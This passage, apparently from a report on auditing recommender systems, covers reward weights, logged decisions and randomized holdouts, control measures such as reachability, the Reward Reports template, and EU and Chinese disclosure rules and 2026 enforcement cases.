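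An auditor should ask for the typical size of each reward term as well as its weight because, as Meta's long-term ad ranking showed, a weight means little without the units of the term it multiplies. Engineers can change some settings while a system is running, such as Douyin's weight on revoked permissions or LinkedIn's targets for visits and clicks, so the auditor also needs the live settings. The auditor should also ask which metric engineers use to choose between versions, because that choice can extend the horizon over which the system is optimized.

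The feature list shows which changes in people the system could detect, and it helps an auditor interpret the logs. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that even logs that record everything that influenced a decision can mislead if the analysis leaves out a feature the system used. In one simulation, a team adds a feature for a day, drops it, and trains the next model on that day's logs. The new model makes worse recommendations, and the click rate recovers only once the training logs come from the system without the feature.

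An auditor can make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system notifies 80% of job seekers and 20% of an equally large group of other people. Half of the job seekers and a tenth of the others visit that day, whether or not they get a notification. Then 42% of the people who got a notification visit, compared with 18% of those who didn't. Notifications seem to add 24 percentage points, although they have no effect. If the auditor knows that the system uses job-seeking as a feature, they can avoid the error by comparing job seekers only with other job seekers.

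A change log is the easiest way to check whether a finding is still current. It should show when engineers changed the reward, weights, horizon or features, and whether the system still runs. A single configuration file can go out of date within days at a company like YouTube, where automated agents run about 100 experiments a week. Published code can also go out of date. For example, X's January 2026 release is a snapshot of one version.

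### Logged decisions and randomized holdouts

To learn what a policy does, an auditor needs records of the inputs to each decision, the action the policy chose, and how likely it was to choose that action. With these records, the auditor can check whether LinkedIn's policy is more likely to notify people when the unread count on the app icon is low. If it is, the records wouldn't show why, because people with few unread notifications may also find the next one more useful.

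The probabilities can also correct the job-seeker error without a feature list. The auditor weights each record by 1 divided by the probability of the action taken, so a notified job seeker counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and any other notified person counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The notified and unnotified groups then both have a visit rate of 30%, and the false effect disappears. The correction fails if the system always makes the same decision in a given situation, as Twitter's older rules did, because the logs then have no cases of a different decision in that situation to compare.

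This method also fails for effects that build up slowly. If each decision is a coin toss, any given sequence of ten decisions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so each matching record has to represent 1,024 people. For two months of daily notifications, even a billion users would not produce enough matching records.

A *randomized holdout* avoids this problem. The company keeps a randomly chosen group of people on a simple rule instead of the learned system, perhaps for six months. Afterwards, both groups receive the same notifications for several weeks. If people who had the learned system still visit more often, it has had a lasting effect on them, such as a stronger habit or more trust in the app. With a million people in each group, the test could reliably detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations.

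This would still not show that the system built habits because its reward favored them. A third group could get a version with the same reward but a discount factor of 0, which makes it ignore future rewards. If the version with the real discount factor creates stronger habits than this one, the weight it gives to future rewards is a likely cause. The comparison would miss habits that both versions build because engineers chose their shared settings for their effect on return visits.

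### What companies choose to publish

Companies publish the systems they want to present, usually after a successful test. If a team tests 20 ineffective changes at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant gain, and a paper about that one would look convincing. The number of unpublished tests therefore matters as much as the published result, but papers rarely give it. Twitter's paper, for example, leaves out the "tuned" policy that appears in the conference poster.

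This selection affects some findings more than others. Engineers write these papers to show that a method raises engagement or revenue, so they tend to be open about influence they consider a success. Kuaishou's engineers wrote that they wanted to strengthen ties between viewers and creators, and Meta's wrote that a good policy makes people more likely to buy later. These statements are credible because the engineers had no reason to make them up. The lack of any mention of annoyance or regret is much weaker evidence, because engineers can easily leave those out.

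Ranking companies by the number of findings against them would penalize those that publish. Kuaishou's papers on its feeds support about ten graded findings, while a company that publishes nothing gets none. A fairer method is to ask every company for the same short list of items and record each refusal as undetermined.

### Audit measures that require access to the system

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, define measures of how much control people have over their own recommendations. One is *reachability*, the highest chance of getting a particular item that a user could achieve by rating other items differently:

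reachability = maximum over f of P(item j appears after k steps, if the user rates items by rule f)

Suppose someone has a 1% chance of seeing a documentary, and could raise this to at most 20% by changing how they rate the next five recommendations. The documentary's reachability is then 0.20. Low reachability means people cannot escape a narrow feed by changing how they respond to it. A second measure, *instability*, is the largest change another user could cause in someone's recommendations by rating items differently.

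Both measures also have a backward-looking version, based on what the system would recommend now if someone had rated past items differently. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who sees mostly cat videos. If bad ratings for those videos would have led to a more varied feed, the narrow feed reflects the person's own choices. If they would have made no difference, the person had little control.

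A design document can establish that ratings affect recommendations, which a causal diagram would show as an arrow. Stability and reachability depend on how strongly each rating matters, and measuring that requires changing the system's inputs and observing the results. An auditor with full access can calculate how a small change in the ratings would change each probability. An auditor who can only submit queries has to try small changes in both directions and estimate the effect from the difference. In the experiments, queries gave the same results as full access for stability but found less reachability. The backward-looking measures also require retraining the system on an edited history, or closely approximating the result.

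Sharma and colleagues tested the measures on about a million public movie ratings from 6,040 users, using recommenders they trained themselves. A simple recommender gave users more reach than a neural network that used the order of their ratings, but also let other users affect their recommendations more. The paper's conclusion that more randomness increases reachability contradicts its experiments, in which reachability gains were much larger, in some cases a thousandfold, when recommendations were less random.

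High reachability would not rule out an incentive to change people. A user might be able to reach any video on a platform while its feed gradually makes their tastes easier to satisfy. To measure that effect, an auditor has to change the recommendations and observe how the person responds, which querying the system alone does not reveal.

### Reward Reports

Better documents would make some of these requests unnecessary. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a template that builders complete before launch and keep updating. It has six sections:

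1. *System details* identify who runs the system, when its reward is in use and whom to contact.
2. *Optimization intent* covers the goal, the planning horizon, the metrics in the reward and known cases of reward hacking.
3. *Institutional interface* covers who is affected and how they can contest decisions.
4. *Implementation* explains how engineers measure and scale the reward, what the system observes and does, and how often they retrain it.
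5. *Evaluation* gives test results and discusses how well they predict behavior in live use.
6. *System maintenance* sets a review schedule, names the events that would trigger an earlier update, and keeps a change log.

Together, these would fill most rows of the audit sheet. The template also covers metrics that engineers use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. Listing those metrics would reveal much of the outer loop, but papers seldom list them in one place.

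One completed example covers MovieLens, a movie recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The site uses supervised learning, but the report treats its ranking score as a reward:

score = 0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings a movie received in the past ten days. The report gives the weights and the scale, so a reader can calculate how much popularity matters. The most popular movie can outrank an unpopular movie with the highest predicted rating only if its predicted-rating rank is above about 0.89.

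The report also states that the system looks only one step ahead, so it is not rewarded for changing people's tastes. The report acknowledges that past recommendations still affect the data, because people can rate only movies they have seen and are more likely to see what the site shows them. It adds that the site records when people rate a movie, not when they watch it, which makes the effects of its recommendations harder to detect.

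Even this report has a gap in its change log, where an auditor would look first. Version 4.0 added a popularity term to the score in November 2014. The log lists that version's new interface and choice of models but not the new term, and only the section on metrics mentions that earlier versions did not use popularity. Such an omission can lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the objective stayed the same.

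Another example, about traffic control at a freeway exit, seems to describe an imagined deployment, but it shows how useful a good log could be. It gives a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward loses half its value in slightly over two minutes. The log records when and why the planning horizon grew from 500 to 800 meters.

Reports on commercial systems are less complete. Meta's engineers helped with one on the chatbot BlenderBot 3, but it does not establish how often Meta would retrain the model or how much weight it would give user feedback. According to a report on MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, the company had not released full details of the algorithm and had documented its data flow poorly. An outsider can use the template to list the missing information, but only the company can supply it.

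A company could also answer every question in the template in general terms and still conceal what an auditor needs. The template asks for the planning horizon but not for the discount factor by name, and it asks how engineers scaled the reward terms without requiring the numbers. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) point out in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that Reward Reports also do not track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They suggest adding standardized measurements and a way to collect complaints from users. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Gilbert also led the work on the original proposal.

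There is little sign that companies use the Reward Reports template, and the project's website lists none that have adopted it. Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the template, argues in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* that many of the most influential systems are hidden inside largely unregulated companies, so it is left to the public to document them. In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues hoped that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups would use the reports.

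### What European law requires

In the European Union, companies now bear some of that burden. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the first supranational regulation to address the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. Its provisions on recommender systems do not mention reward functions or planning horizons.

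Article 27 comes closest to requiring public disclosure. Online platforms must explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, these include the most significant criteria for deciding what to suggest. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, platforms must also explain the parameters' relative importance, but they don't have to disclose every parameter.

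A platform could plausibly comply with Article 27 by writing that it recommends videos based mainly on what people watch and less on what they like. An auditor would learn something about the state from this, but not whether the system is rewarded for a single view or for two months of return visits. For a feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, the criteria and the objective are nearly the same, so the disclosure can reveal quite a lot. But a reinforcement learning system uses its reward during training, so a platform can explain why a video appeared without mentioning the reward.

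Under Article 34, the largest platforms must also assess the risks their systems create, including risks from the design of their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. An independent auditor must check their compliance every year. A careful risk assessment would consider the reward and horizon, because they determine whether a system is rewarded for building habits in its users. But the Act does not prescribe that analysis, so a platform could assess its feed by measuring harmful content without examining what the feed optimizes.

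Article 40 requires more disclosure, though mostly not to the public. It gives regulators and approved researchers access to platform data, and it lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender system's design, logic, functioning and testing, which is broad enough to cover reward weights and discount factors. Researchers could use the article to request logged decisions if their project concerns the risks the Act covers. But a right to existing data does not by itself oblige a platform to run a new holdout experiment, so even a successful request may not show whether a system changes people.

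### Enforcement cases in 2026

Three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 concerned designs that keep people using an app. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations. It found that the constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

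In July, the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists notifications and recommendation algorithms among the features at issue, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. Anyone who opens the app can see infinite scroll and autoplay, so a regulator can object to them without knowing what the underlying system optimizes.

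The case closest to an audit of incentives came in early November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps recommending similar and possibly harmful videos. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission found TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor done enough to reduce it.

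In the European Commission's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the feed treats signals such as watching and liking as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of the same. This gives an auditor two state features and a pattern of behavior, but not the reward, weights or horizon. The same behavior could come from a system that only predicts what people will watch next or from one that has learned to make their tastes easier to satisfy.

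The Commission doesn't need to distinguish between the two, because the alleged breach is a failure to assess and reduce a risk. It can establish that without showing what TikTok's system is rewarded for, so enforcement could succeed without ever making the reward public. Enforcement has also been slow. The November finding was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

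Lawsuits are another way to get internal documents, since courts can order companies to produce them. An auditor who finds a reward weight or launch metric in a court record should note its date and the system version it describes. Gilbert and colleagues wanted Reward Reports to let people contest design choices in court, which would be easier if companies had already written those choices down.

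### China's algorithm filings

China requires companies to file information about their algorithms with the government. Mehta and colleagues describe a form that asks for short written answers, with sections for the algorithm's risks, how the company prevents them, and a security self-assessment. They mention no question about reward or horizon, and they argue that companies can discuss social effects in general terms without explaining which parts of a system might cause them.

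The public portion of one filing supports this concern. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined this filing, which covers the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network. They concluded, as quoted by Mehta and colleagues, that the information was so general that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed it. The government may have received more information. By comparison, Kuaishou's paper on RLUR, which the company published voluntarily, gives the reward terms, their weights and the discount factor.
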